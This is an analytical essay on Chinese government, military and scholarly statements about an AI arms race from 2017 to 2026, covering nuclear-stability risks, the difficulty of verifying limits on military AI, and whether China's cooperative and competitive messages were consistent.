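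CAICT's white paper does not bind its parent ministry and has far less authority than the AIDP, in which the State Council did not mention arms races. But CAICT presumably considered an arms race a real danger, since it advised the government to avoid one. The year before the white paper, the ministry had called for China to seize a historic opportunity in AI, so the same part of the government both encouraged rapid progress and warned about where it might lead.

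Chinese officials expressed similar worries to Gregory Allen in 2018. One told him that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", because a government that risks machines instead of soldiers may be more willing to attack. Others feared that countries would misread each other's AI systems and escalate a conflict by accident, since there were no accepted norms for using them. Jack Ma, the chairman of Alibaba, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 that global competition over AI could lead to war.

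### The "algorithm race"

In July 2019 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association wrote about an arms race for a foreign audience in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications*, a discussion paper for a workshop that the UN's disarmament office organised with two American research centres. The association is formally non-governmental. Its secretary-general, Yang Yi, had warned at the Xiangshan Forum of "wild growth" in new technologies.

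The association said that competition for leadership in AI had been under way for some time, and listed more than ten governments, including China's, that had published AI strategies in 2017 and 2018. It then quoted Fu Ying's prediction that "an algorithm race between AI powers is likely to emerge", and compared such a race to the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. An algorithm is the set of steps a computer follows, so countries in such a race would compete more over the quality of their software than the number of their weapons.

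The comparison with the Cold War made the association pessimistic. Washington and Moscow had eventually signed agreements to limit their weapons, but the association thought a similar agreement on algorithms unlikely "given the current state of major power relations". It also likened AI to electricity, which nobody could forbid a country to use. Better relations between China and the United States might remove the political obstacle, but AI would still be hard to restrict because it is a general technology with many harmless uses.

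The association also said the race might bring an era of "flash wars" between automated systems, because people would be too slow to direct the defence if both sides used very fast missiles and large groups of drones. PLA writers had reached a similar conclusion about speed, but many saw it as an opportunity. The association wanted people to keep making the final decisions and be able to take over at any time, which it considered the hardest problem in combining soldiers with machines. It did not explain how an officer could take over a battle moving too fast for people to follow.

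### How AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence

The most detailed Chinese warnings concerned nuclear weapons and came out of a workshop in Beijing on 6 and 7 September 2018. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held it with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman, ed., 2019) collects the resulting essays by experts from China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, who wrote in a personal capacity.

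Nuclear deterrence works when each side knows that it cannot destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack and would therefore suffer retaliation. Specialists call the ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. In its narrowest sense, strategic stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first. The Chinese authors described several ways AI could give one side such a reason.

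#### Finding the missiles

Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, started from the fact that China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. China therefore puts missiles on vehicles that move and hide, so an American president could not be sure of destroying them all. Chinese strategists call this doubt "first-strike uncertainty".

A calculation shows why the doubt is so effective. Suppose that China had 50 mobile launchers and that the United States had a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances were independent, the probability of destroying all 50 would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.5 per cent. If better intelligence raised the chance for each launcher to 99 per cent, the probability of destroying all 50 would rise to about 60 per cent. A modest improvement in finding individual launchers could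 therefore remove most of the protection China gets from having many of them.

Li thought AI could bring such an improvement, because software is good at recognising objects in satellite and drone pictures. It might also work out the rules that govern how Chinese units deploy, which routes they take and where they would launch from. That would be worse for China than the discovery of one launcher, because it could expose many at once. China would then have to keep its weapons on higher alert, and both countries would be more inclined to fire first in a crisis.

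As evidence, Li cited a 2017 study in which University of Missouri researchers trained a program on 2,200 satellite images of air defence missile sites and used it to search for such sites in China. The program finished in 42 minutes, with about 90 per cent accuracy, while a person would have needed nearly 60 hours. But an air defence site is much easier to find than a truck that can drive into a tunnel, and Li acknowledged that the program had trouble with camouflage. The study shows that AI can search large areas quickly, which is only one of the things an attacker would need.

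Li saw a similar danger at sea, where AI could help to pick out the sound of a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. But in a conventional war, the same ability could make a navy less likely to mistake such a submarine for an ordinary one, sink it and so start a nuclear war.

Some Chinese participants at the workshop drew an alarming conclusion from this reasoning. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. According to Saalman, one Chinese expert said that the promise had not changed, but that American advances could turn China's second strike into a "third strike", meaning that repeated attacks might leave China nothing to retaliate with. In that case, the expert said, China would have to take countermeasures in advance. A foreign general could easily take "in advance" to mean that China would attack first, though the expert did not say so.

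#### Attacks through computer networks

Liu Yangyue taught at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. His chapter dealt with how states deter attacks in cyberspace, either by making them hard to carry out or by threatening to punish the attacker.

Machine learning might help defence systems learn from earlier attacks and respond faster to new ones, and it might help identify who wrote a piece of code by comparing fragments. But attackers can deceive a system that learns, for example by feeding it false data during training. More seriously, Liu expected AI to change who could carry out a major attack. When the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, the skill and intelligence it required narrowed the suspects to a few states. If AI could find weak points and adapt an attack automatically, a small group might manage something comparable, and the difficulty of an attack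 would no longer help identify the attacker.

The danger is that a nuclear power might blame the wrong country for an attack on its weapons or command system. Liu did not predict this, and he concluded that AI's overall effect was unclear because it helps both attackers and defenders. His judgement was more cautious than that of the other Chinese authors. He also warned that because defenders need large amounts of data, countries might form blocs to share it, making agreement on common rules even harder.

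#### Cheaper wars

Jiang Tianjiao, of Shanghai International Studies University, thought the main danger was that war would become too easy. He argued that the memory of suffering in two world wars had helped to restrain governments. Machines that fight in place of soldiers would weaken this restraint, and might make war profitable for the companies that supply the machines. Like Li Xiang, he thought AI could reduce the uncertainty that protects nuclear forces. He also warned that an unmanned submarine might launch a weapon by accident.

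Jiang also gave the clearest account of how an arms race would develop. He argued that major powers compete for a new technology because it gives the first country to master it more power. The technology then spreads faster than they expected, and since none of them can keep it to itself, they "engage in an arms race until non-proliferation becomes in their common interest". He based this pattern on nuclear weapons and computer attacks. The nuclear precedent is not reassuring, because the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads before they agreed on serious limits.

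But Jiang suspected that people were exaggerating AI's military importance. He noted that Chinese strategic thought puts people and their political aims above technology. He wrote that AI might help an army defeat an enemy but do much less to persuade an enemy not to fight, because leaders do not make that decision by calculation alone. He cited scholars who had shown how often leaders misjudge one another, including Robert Jervis, who described the security dilemma.

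#### Cai Cuihong's five paths

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, took the broadest view. She opened by noting that AI and unmanned vehicles had earned the name of a "second nuclear weapon", and wrote that the world was entering a new cold war driven by AI, or might already have started one. She identified five ways in which AI could affect strategic stability:

- **Nuclear weapons.** AI could improve early warning and so prevent a launch by mistake, but it could also help an enemy to find nuclear weapons or shoot down those that survived a first attack.
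- **Conventional forces.** AI could make ordinary weapons and command systems so much better that countries without it would have to turn to unconventional methods.
- **National strength.** AI could change how power is distributed by raising productivity throughout an economy.
- **Behaviour in a crisis.** A conventional attack might threaten nuclear forces, or a hacked drone might crash and look like a deliberate provocation.
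- **Anxiety.** Governments might fear that others would overtake them, write the rules without them or deprive them of great-power status.

Cai thought that AI could steady relations in some cases by letting each country see more clearly what the other's forces were doing, which might make both less afraid of a surprise. But she expected most of the effects to be harmful, and her account of anxiety explains why a race might start even if AI proved less useful to militaries than expected. A government that fears being overtaken pursues an advantage for its own sake, without waiting to find out whether the technology works. Its rivals become suspicious and do the same. She wrote that "strategic stability is worth pursuing instead of strategic advantage."

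She blamed the United States for much of this and accused the Trump administration of a cold war mentality. She also criticized Chinese experts, many of whom, she wrote, instinctively regarded any American action that might hurt China as "containment". American scholars and politicians, in turn, assumed that China secretly meant to challenge American dominance. If both countries believed that conflict was inevitable, they might cause it. Few other Chinese writers of the time described both sides of the security dilemma so plainly.

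Cai also disagreed with the state news agency Xinhua, which had told Americans in March 2018 that AI was not a winner-take-all game. She thought a "winner-takes-all" result among countries was possible, but that countries could also copy each other increasingly quickly. Britain had been decades or even centuries ahead of China in technology at the time of the First Opium War, but a developing country could now match advances such as smartphones and cashless payment within a year or two.

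However, she shared some of the anxiety she described. She wrote that a country which did not occupy the "commanding heights" of AI would struggle to have a prominent place in world affairs, and that whoever made the first breakthroughs would dominate future development. A reader in Beijing could take those passages as a reason to speed up AI development.

#### What Chinese engineers were working on

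The Chinese chapters mostly described dangers to China from American technology. Saalman, who contributed two chapters, described some of the Chinese technology. She reviewed more than 300 Chinese technical articles on AI and hypersonic glide vehicles, weapons that travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course to avoid missile defences. Engineers from the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, were working with civilian universities on using AI to steer glide vehicles. China had also left it unclear whether its DF-ZF glide vehicle would carry a nuclear warhead.

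Technical articles help explain why Americans might also feel threatened, although they do not prove that a weapon works or that the government means to deploy it. Saalman concluded that China was moving towards a more offensive posture because it feared a surprise American attack. An American strategist could therefore make Li Xiang's argument about China, saying that Chinese weapons able to evade defences and strike quickly made a crisis more dangerous, and could use those weapons to justify the surveillance that worried Li.

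### Two forecasts from late 2019

In a 2019 article in a Chinese academic journal, *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* ("Artificial Intelligence and International Relations in the Next Ten Years"), Huang Zhong of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies forecast that AI would set off a new arms race. Later in the article, Huang wrote that countries had already begun one and expected the competition to become fiercer.

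Huang saw less danger to nuclear deterrence than the SIPRI chapters described. In Huang's view, nuclear weapons are so destructive that millimetre accuracy is not essentially different from kilometre accuracy, so AI would add little to an attack. The victim could still retaliate within seconds, and even a successful attacker would have to live through the climate disaster that followed. A large nuclear war between major powers would therefore remain almost impossible.

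Huang's point about accuracy is right for an attack on a city but wrong for an attack on nuclear forces, which is the kind Li Xiang was worried about. Missile silos are built to survive fairly close explosions, and an attacker has to find a mobile launcher before accuracy matters. Huang's other points are stronger, since an attacker who left only a few missiles intact could still lose several cities.

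Huang was more worried about weaker countries and argued that AI would reduce the casualties and cost of war for the United States and European powers, making them readier to attack small states. Those states would then have more reason to acquire nuclear weapons. Huang also warned that terrorists might obtain killer robots. Most of Huang's military examples were American, such as a Pentagon project for swarms of at least 250 robots that could support a small unit in a city. Huang did not consider in the article whether China's own military AI might alarm its smaller neighbours in the same way.

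An Gang, of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua University, was also pessimistic in the December 2019 essay that described China as ready for strategic competition. An wrote that cooperation between China and the United States on developing AI was "virtually impossible" and that "vicious competition" was close. An wrote that both countries wanted to lead, and described a mood of "technological patriotism" in China that recalled the Mao-era programme to build nuclear weapons and a satellite.

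An added that third countries could also drive an arms race, a cause that accounts of Chinese–American rivalry usually omit. AI is fairly easy to acquire, so a medium-sized country in a difficult military position might be the first to use it aggressively. The major powers would then have to spend more in response, even if neither had wanted to. This makes a purely Chinese–American agreement less useful, because each government would still have to prepare for third countries. An also recalled that cautious leaders and naval commanders had ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and asked who would step in if a terrorist group or an AI system caused the next crisis.

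### Why an agreement would be hard to check

At least one senior PLA scholar wanted limits on military AI but saw why they might be hard to enforce. At a private meeting during the World Peace Forum in July 2018, the scholar who told Allen how hard AI was to monitor also supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robots. He was one unnamed man talking to foreigners, so his remarks are not evidence of PLA policy.

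An arms control agreement usually has to define what it limits and let each side detect cheating early enough to respond. Nuclear missiles suit such an agreement fairly well because they are expensive, few countries can make them, and satellite images show silos and submarine bases. AI differs in each of these respects.

Military AI is cheap, at least in the forms the PLA scholar had in mind, and developing it leaves little for satellites to photograph. Two drones that look identical may also have very different abilities, and an army could install new software after inspectors had left. Inspectors could learn more by reading the code, but no military would willingly show a rival how its weapons choose targets.

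AI also spreads easily, because researchers publish their methods and anyone can copy a program. Limits agreed between two governments would therefore not stop a third from catching up, which was why An worried about medium-sized powers and terrorists. In a later review, Zhu and colleagues pointed out that, for the same reason, an expensive technological lead might not last. In principle this should make a race less attractive, but they thought governments were too afraid of falling behind to act on it.

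The same technology has civilian and military uses. CNAS gave the example of SenseTime, whose face recognition for consumers shared technology with the systems it sold to Chinese police and intelligence agencies. A treaty banning the underlying software would also ban unlocking a phone with one's face, while a ban on military use alone would depend on knowing what each customer did with the software.

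Dual use was a bigger obstacle to verification in China because official policy was to move civilian AI into defence. The Chinese writers generally presented dual use as a property of the technology. They did not suggest that Beijing could make verification easier by keeping military and civilian research further apart.

Some limits are still possible despite these difficulties. Governments can count large drones and unmanned submarines even if they cannot inspect the software. They can also agree on rules of behaviour, such as keeping unmanned vessels away from each other's nuclear submarines, and watch whether the other side complies. In the SIPRI volume, the Japanese diplomat Nishida Michiru recommended such rules for this reason. American participants at the project's workshops doubted that older agreements, which had restricted the development and testing of weapons, could work for AI.

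### The remedies, and what was missing

The Chinese authors proposed several steps, which differ greatly in how easily another country could check them.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange information about AI in strategic weapons | Li Xiang | Only as far as each government chose to disclose it |
| Keep people in control of nuclear weapons | Li Xiang | Hardly, without access to the command system |
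| Promise not to attack critical infrastructure through computer networks | Li Xiang | Partly, since the victim might not know who was responsible |
| Set up communication channels for a crisis | Cai Cuihong | Yes, by using them |
| Study the weaknesses of AI systems together | Cai Cuihong | Yes, for the shared research |
| Develop norms and laws early | Jiang Tianjiao | It would depend on the rule |

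Li also advised the weaker nuclear power, in practice China, to use AI to plan the movements of its missiles around satellite passes, improve camouflage and decoys, and make its submarines quieter. These steps might strengthen deterrence, since a country that trusts its missiles to survive has less reason to fire them early. But they are also moves in an arms race, because the other side would probably respond with better sensors. Li further suggested using AI to help missiles get through American defences, a step Washington would find harder to accept as defensive.

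Li proposed broader limits on autonomous weapons than China officially supported. He counted armed drones, smart ammunition and combat robots as lethal autonomous weapons, and wanted to limit the production and deployment of any that could not identify targets accurately enough. China's April 2018 definition excluded most such weapons, and the ban it proposed covered only use. Li's chapter shows that a Chinese specialist at a state-owned company's research centre could publish abroad a stricter view than his government's, though Li did not mention the difference.

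The arms control association mainly asked states to define autonomous weapons, decide who was responsible when one broke the law, and work out how to guarantee human control. It recommended self-restraint and confidence-building measures (steps such as sharing information that make governments less suspicious of each other), and wanted the United Nations to lead. In An's view, limits on military AI could be a subject for talks between China and the United States, but An expected the talks to control risks, not to end the competition.

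None of these authors proposed a numerical limit on weapons, an inspection system or a particular Chinese programme that Beijing might give up in return for an American concession. Saalman found that the volume's most concrete ideas about arms control came from the Japanese, Russian and South Korean contributors. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian, suggested adding autonomous combat aircraft to an existing European agreement under which governments exchange military information. Two South Korean nuclear engineers wanted the next review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to discuss nuclear-powered underwater drones.

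Chinese participants suggested holding talks in forums including BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by China and Russia. The United States belongs to neither, and American participants doubted that these groups could set aside their political agendas. Such talks might produce a common Chinese and Russian position, but they could not resolve Li Xiang's fear of American surveillance.

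This vagueness is understandable. The technology was new, the scholars did not negotiate for their government, and a Chinese scholar who publicly proposed cutting a PLA programme would have taken a considerable risk. Western specialists were not close to a workable treaty either. But without a specific offer, the American government had little to respond to.

Zhu and colleagues were more specific in 2023, when they discussed limiting autonomous weapons by range, ammunition and degree of autonomy. They also suggested that the Chinese and American governments agree not to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, which is roughly what Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024. But they had no solution to the problem of checking compliance, and asked how anyone could enforce a ban on secretly corrupting an enemy's data or labelling a military site as civilian. They also cited Li Zheng's October 2019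 argument that the two countries were already caught in a security dilemma, in which Americans saw China's AI as a threat and China believed it had to develop faster to withstand American pressure.

### The Beijing AI Principles

Chinese institutions also published two sets of general principles for AI in 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the science ministry and the city government, released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May. It drafted them with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry group that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

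The principles cover research, use and governance. As the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association summarised them, developers should serve the interests of humankind, people should understand and consent to AI's effects on their rights, and society should be cautious about replacing human work. Under the governance principle on harmony and cooperation, organisations, regions and countries should work together "to avoid malicious AI race".

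The clause is closer to a warning about an arms race than anything in the AIDP, but it does not define "malicious". The word could apply to governments building dangerous weapons, or to companies that release unsafe products to beat their competitors. The second reading fits the rest of the document better, since scientists and companies wrote it and it does not mention armed forces or weapons. Another principle holds that AI should not be used to harm human beings. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every AI weapon, but the scientists and companies did not say they meant it to apply to soldiers, and they had no power over the PLA.

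### The science ministry's eight principles

The eight principles of June 2019 had more official standing because they came from an expert committee that the science ministry had set up to advise on governing AI. Its chairman was Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who had told the World Peace Forum that China was in a race of two giants with the United States.

The committee asked developers to prevent misuse and supported international dialogue on common rules, but it did not mention an arms race or set any rules for military AI. An thought two of the principles, responsibility and controllability, were the most likely to win international agreement. That may be true because they are so general. The Pentagon also wanted its AI to be responsible and governable while it continued to develop weapons.

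General principles can prepare the way for stricter rules, but by 2019 many sets of principles already existed. Zeng Yi, an AI ethicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, counted more than 40 worldwide and found that none covered more than 65 per cent of what the others proposed. He thought a single global set was unnecessary and that countries should coordinate their standards instead.

Some institutions behind the Beijing principles, including Tsinghua and Baidu, were also working on military AI, and neither set of principles required them to stop.

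## Were the two messages consistent?

Chinese officials and scholars denied that there was a race, called for cooperation or urged China to lead, but most worded their statements loosely enough not to rule out the other positions. Similarly, Tsinghua University could help write the Beijing AI Principles and still work on military AI.

People who call the two messages inconsistent may mean that the statements contradict each other, that the speakers did not believe what they said, or that China's conduct did not match its words. Each charge needs its own evidence, because insincere statements can still be consistent with each other, and a government can ignore the advice of an official who is sincere.

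### The cases side by side

| Case | Speaker | Main audience | Language | Answer to the claim of a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | State Council | Chinese officials | Chinese, with a short official summary in English | There is competition and China should lead |
| Weapons proposal, April 2018 | Diplomats in Geneva | Other governments | English text | States should act together, but only on a very narrow class of weapons |
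| Letter to Shanghai, September 2018 | Xi Jinping | Foreign and Chinese guests | Chinese, with the main sentences in English | No direct answer, but a call to cooperate |
| Politburo speech, October 2018 | Xi Jinping | Party leaders and officials | Chinese, with less detail in English | There is competition and China should lead |
| Xiangshan Forum, October 2018 | A general and an arms executive | Foreign officers and officials | Known mainly from foreign delegates' accounts in English | China should catch up, and military AI is inevitable |
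| State media, 2018–2019 | Journalists | Mostly foreign readers | Mostly English | There is no race, or the United States is causing one |
| Fu Ying, 2018–2019 | A legislator, later head of a think tank | Foreign and Chinese experts | Chinese and English | The danger is shared and states should act together |
| CAICT and the scholars, 2018–2019 | A ministry's institute and academics | The Chinese government and foreign specialists | Chinese and English | An arms race is a danger and states should avoid it |

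Foreigners mostly heard about cooperation and Chinese officials mostly heard about leadership, but there were large exceptions. Major General Ding Xiangrong told foreign officers that the PLA meant to close the gap with the strongest militaries. CAICT, writing in Chinese, urged its own government to avoid arms races.

The rank of the source matters more than the number of statements on each side. The State Council, in its plan, and Xi, in his speech to the Politburo, both told officials to compete, and officials had to act on those instructions. Nobody who warned of an arms race in these years had the authority to give such an order.

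### Contradiction, sincerity and conduct

Few of the statements contradict each other outright. China can aim to lead the world in AI while denying that the winner takes everything. An official could obey both of Xi's 2018 messages by sharing whatever technology was not "core".

The sharpest conflict is between CAICT's advice that the Chinese government avoid an AI arms race and Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi's advice that the armed forces use AI to leap ahead. Beijing could not follow both pieces of advice if the United States responded to each Chinese advance with one of its own.

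Sincerity is harder to judge. A warning is more credible when the speaker gains nothing from it, so CAICT's advice to its own government is better evidence of real worry than a speech to foreign guests. There is almost no evidence either way for Xi. He told the Politburo to prevent the risks of AI, but his published remarks from 2018 do not mention an arms race.

Gregory Allen wrote in his paper for CNAS that China's development and export of increasingly autonomous weapons ran counter to its "stated goals of avoiding an AI arms race". This overstates the official standing of those goals. Diplomats, a ministry's think tank and Fu Ying had expressed worry about an arms race, but the State Council had not made avoiding one a goal of policy. China's conduct did not match the impression its diplomats gave, but it broke no definite promise, because China had made hardly any.

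### Deliberate deception

In a Washington Times column (2019) published eight days after Trump's executive order on AI, Cheryl Chumley drew the harshest conclusion from Allen's paper. She wrote that China could not "have it both ways", and accused it of pursuing dominance while "pretending concerns of war" to constrain everyone else. She compared this with climate policy, where she thought China made demands of rich countries that it did not meet itself.

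If she was right, Chinese officials should have hidden their ambitions from foreigners, warned about arms races only when foreigners were listening, and proposed limits that required China to give up nothing. The weapons proposal in Geneva fits the last prediction very well, since its definition excluded almost every weapon an army would want.

The evidence fits the other predictions poorly. Chumley herself wrote that the State Council had "openly announced" its plan. She also noted that CAICT had pressed the government to avoid arms races, which would be an unlikely way to deceive Americans. Another of her examples, Jack Ma, was a businessman rather than an official. She left out Allen's caution that a government can sincerely lament an arms race while taking part in it.

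A better argument for suspicion than hers is that a state expecting to cheat gains from a treaty that others obey, and cheating on limits to military AI would be hard to detect. This justifies insisting on verification but not refusing to talk. Neither China nor the United States proposed a way to verify limits on AI weapons in these years.

### Economic leadership without a military race

A kinder interpretation is that China's leaders wanted to lead the world economically but opposed a military race. If so, the competitive language should appear in documents about industry and science, and restraint in documents about defence.

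The political scientist Jinghan Zeng supplied the best evidence for the economic half of this. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng 2020) argued that foreigners had mistaken a loose slogan for a master plan. Fourteen provinces announced 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council issued its national plan in July 2017. Many of the provincial plans that followed were old ones that local officials had relabelled in the hope of attracting money from Beijing.

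National and local targets for the AI industry were barely coordinated. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. Eleven provinces and cities set targets that added up to 344 billion, including 100 billion for Shanghai alone. One estimate put the national industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019.

Provinces competed for the same engineers, companies and famous guests. In 2018, more than eight of them held AI conferences, including the Shanghai conference that received Xi's letter. In 2019, total financing for Chinese AI companies fell by about 35 per cent.

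Local economic motives make some alarming spending figures weaker evidence of an arms race. Allen put Chinese government spending on AI in the tens of billions of dollars, and at least two regional governments had each pledged 100 billion yuan. According to Zeng, local officials mostly wanted growth in their own districts, and some subsidies went to companies that only pretended to work on AI. An official in Guangxi who hoped for an AI industry worth 3 billion yuan was competing with neighbouring provinces rather than with the US military.

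Zeng concluded that "the AI economy is the primary goal, and geopolitical leverage is the add-on". He conceded, though, that Xi's remarks about gaining the initiative in global competition clearly showed a great-power mindset, so the economic explanation fits the provinces better than the central government.

China's defence policy contradicts the view that its leaders wanted only economic leadership in AI. That view predicts restraint in the PLA, which Zeng's article did not examine. Xi ordered the armed forces to speed up "intelligentization", and the AIDP called for military-civil integration, although leaders who wanted only economic leadership would have had good reason to keep civilian and military AI separate.

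### Different institutions

China may have had no single message because its institutions held different views. If so, diplomats would talk about restraint, military officers about capability, and ministries about economic growth, and each would say much the same thing to any audience.

The Xiangshan Forum is strong evidence for this. Ding and the arms executive Zeng Yi told foreigners there roughly what PLA writers were telling each other in Chinese. This is hard to explain as deception but consistent with officers believing what they wrote. Civilian policy was divided too. Jinghan Zeng described four central bodies fighting for control of it: the planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator.

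But some of the differences appeared within a single institution or person. Xi sent both of the 2018 messages. The science ministry helped draft a competitive national plan, and its expert committee later wrote eight cooperative principles. At least one PLA scholar wanted something like arms control. These institutions were also not independent, since the Politburo Standing Committee approved the plan and the Party commands the PLA. If the leadership let its diplomats and officers say different things for years, it presumably saw little harm in that.

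Jinghan Zeng's work on security language helps to explain why one institution might send two different messages. Political scientists say that leaders "securitize" an issue when they present it as a security threat to justify unusual efforts. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Zeng argued that Beijing was doing this with AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Long-standing anxiety about technological backwardness and the Party's concern for its own hold on power made such language persuasive.

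Contrary to a common assumption, a government is not necessarily more candid with its own officials than with foreigners. When the State Council warned officials that other countries were rushing ahead, it was also trying to prompt action, so it had reason to make the contest sound urgent. The documents that stress competition are therefore good evidence of what Beijing wanted officials to do, but weaker evidence of how dangerous its leaders thought the contest was.

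Zeng warned that the method could make Chinese AI inward-looking and nationalist, which would damage the industry. It also mobilised American readers, which Beijing had not intended.

### A security dilemma

In a security dilemma, an official can sincerely fear a race and still join it, because holding back alone would be worse. Allen suggested this when he declined to treat China's military programmes as proof that its officials were insincere. If he was right, we would expect Chinese writers to watch the United States closely, explain their own country's programmes by pointing to American ones, and sound more anxious than triumphant.

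For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Jinghan Zeng searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. He found 140, published between 1988 and 2022. Ninety mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined. Interest was slight until 2015, then grew quickly after the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy and as AlphaGo won its matches.

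The tone was anxious. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University argued that China could catch up in older kinds of equipment by buying more, but warned that in intelligent warfare, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up." Zeng found that most writers hoped to narrow the gap and few discussed overtaking the United States. Americans feared losing their lead. Zeng thought each side's fear could lead it to invest more, until the race became "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

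A search of this kind finds people who work on military AI, who tend to favour it. Most of the authors belonged to military institutes, universities and companies. Two, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but hardly any others did. Zeng also cautioned that the articles did not state the PLA's official position. Still, the authors were writing in Chinese for other specialists, so they had little reason to fake anxiety for an American audience.

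Liu's call to leap ahead and Xi's wish for the armed forces to surpass those ahead of them are harder to reconcile with China's rejection of an arms race. Qi Haotian, a Chinese scholar, raised this objection in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. Qi wrote that China has often said it does not seek an AI arms race, but neither country is willing to look weak, and each treats the other's new systems as pressure to match them. He thought this was worse than a simple security dilemma because both countries wanted to use AI to change the balance in their own favour, not just preserve it.

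The difference matters because China and the United States can calm each other with enough reassurance if they want only safety, but if each also wants an advantage, they will still want it once the fear is gone. The point cannot be dismissed as American suspicion, since Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua published Qi's essay.

The security dilemma still explains more of the cases than anything else does. It accounts for CAICT's warning, the PLA's attention to the Third Offset and Li Xiang's fear for China's nuclear missiles. But it does not explain the definition China offered in Geneva, because a government that feared a race in autonomous weapons should have wanted a ban to cover the weapons its rivals were building.

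### The same test for the United States

Ryan Hass and Zach Balin, in their Brookings paper on US-China relations, found that "public statements and national plans from both governments" had reinforced a zero-sum dynamic. They thought this picture hid the important fact that the two countries were together pulling ahead of the rest of the world. About half of the world's roughly 4,500 AI companies were in the United States, and a third were in China.

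American statements also contained two messages. Trump's 2019 order promised both to protect America's lead and to collaborate with foreign partners, much as the Chinese plan combined leadership with openness, so the charge of contradiction seems to apply to both governments.

On military AI the United States was more consistent, mainly because it had promised less. It rejected a treaty on autonomous weapons and kept developing the ones it considered useful. A Pentagon directive that Qi describes did set some limits. Designers must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But a government that says it will compete, and does, can do as much to cause an arms race as one that competes while saying it would rather not.

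Americans also attributed statements to China that its documents did not contain. Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, said that when China declares it will do "whatever it takes to surpass the United States", it will get a response. The AIDP has no such sentence and names no rival. But the United States did respond. Hass and Balin listed tighter screening of investment, scrutiny of academic exchanges, tariffs and more prosecutions for economic espionage. They defended America's right to protect itself, but an anxious Chinese official would have seen the same measures as containment.

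American language has since become more openly competitive. The Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*, and in 2026 Xiao Qian of Fu Ying's centre complained that talk of "winning the AI race" dominated policy discussion in the United States. While the race was still official policy, the White House agreed in September 2026 to talks with China on AI, which it named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

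### From the 2023 initiative to the 2026 export controls

The cooperative statements of 2018 and 2019 became more official over time rather than fading or staying vague, which suggests they were more than a reply to foreign criticism. In October 2023 China's Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and supported discussion of an international governing body within the United Nations. It asked all states, "especially major powers", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI.

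The word "developing" is new, since China's 2018 proposal concerned only the use of weapons. But nobody can check whether a country is being prudent, and the text does not mention an arms race. China was much more direct about trade, opposing exclusive blocs that obstruct other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that cut supply chains, a year after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips.

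Chinese officials also had their own reasons to talk about risk. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that the American chatbot's success alarmed Beijing both as a sign that China was falling behind and as a danger to the Party's control of ideas. China responded with rules on generative AI meant to preserve stability at home. When its diplomats call for safe and controllable AI, some of the dangers they have in mind are political ones that Americans do not share.

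By January 2025 the warning about competition was coming from a vice premier. Ding Xuexiang said at Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In July the government described AI as "an international public good" in *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Xinhua.

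Xi spoke in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, at the conference to which he had sent a letter eight years earlier. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that he said AI should be a "symphony of global cooperation" and not one country's solo. He also condemned "overstretching" the concept of national security and putting one's own security above that of others.

His offers were more specific than those in the letter. China would give 30 countries access to a weather warning system and provide developing countries with 5,000 training places over five years. Just before the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Most of this was for developing countries, where China also wants customers and allies, and none of it limited Chinese AI.

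The other message followed almost immediately, as it had in 2018. That July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The draft covered restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but excluded access through websites and apps, as well as technology already public in papers and open-source releases.

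Officials presented the draft as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) combined protecting core technologies with a commitment to "high-level openness" in one sentence. China was now giving both messages to the same English-language readers on the same day.

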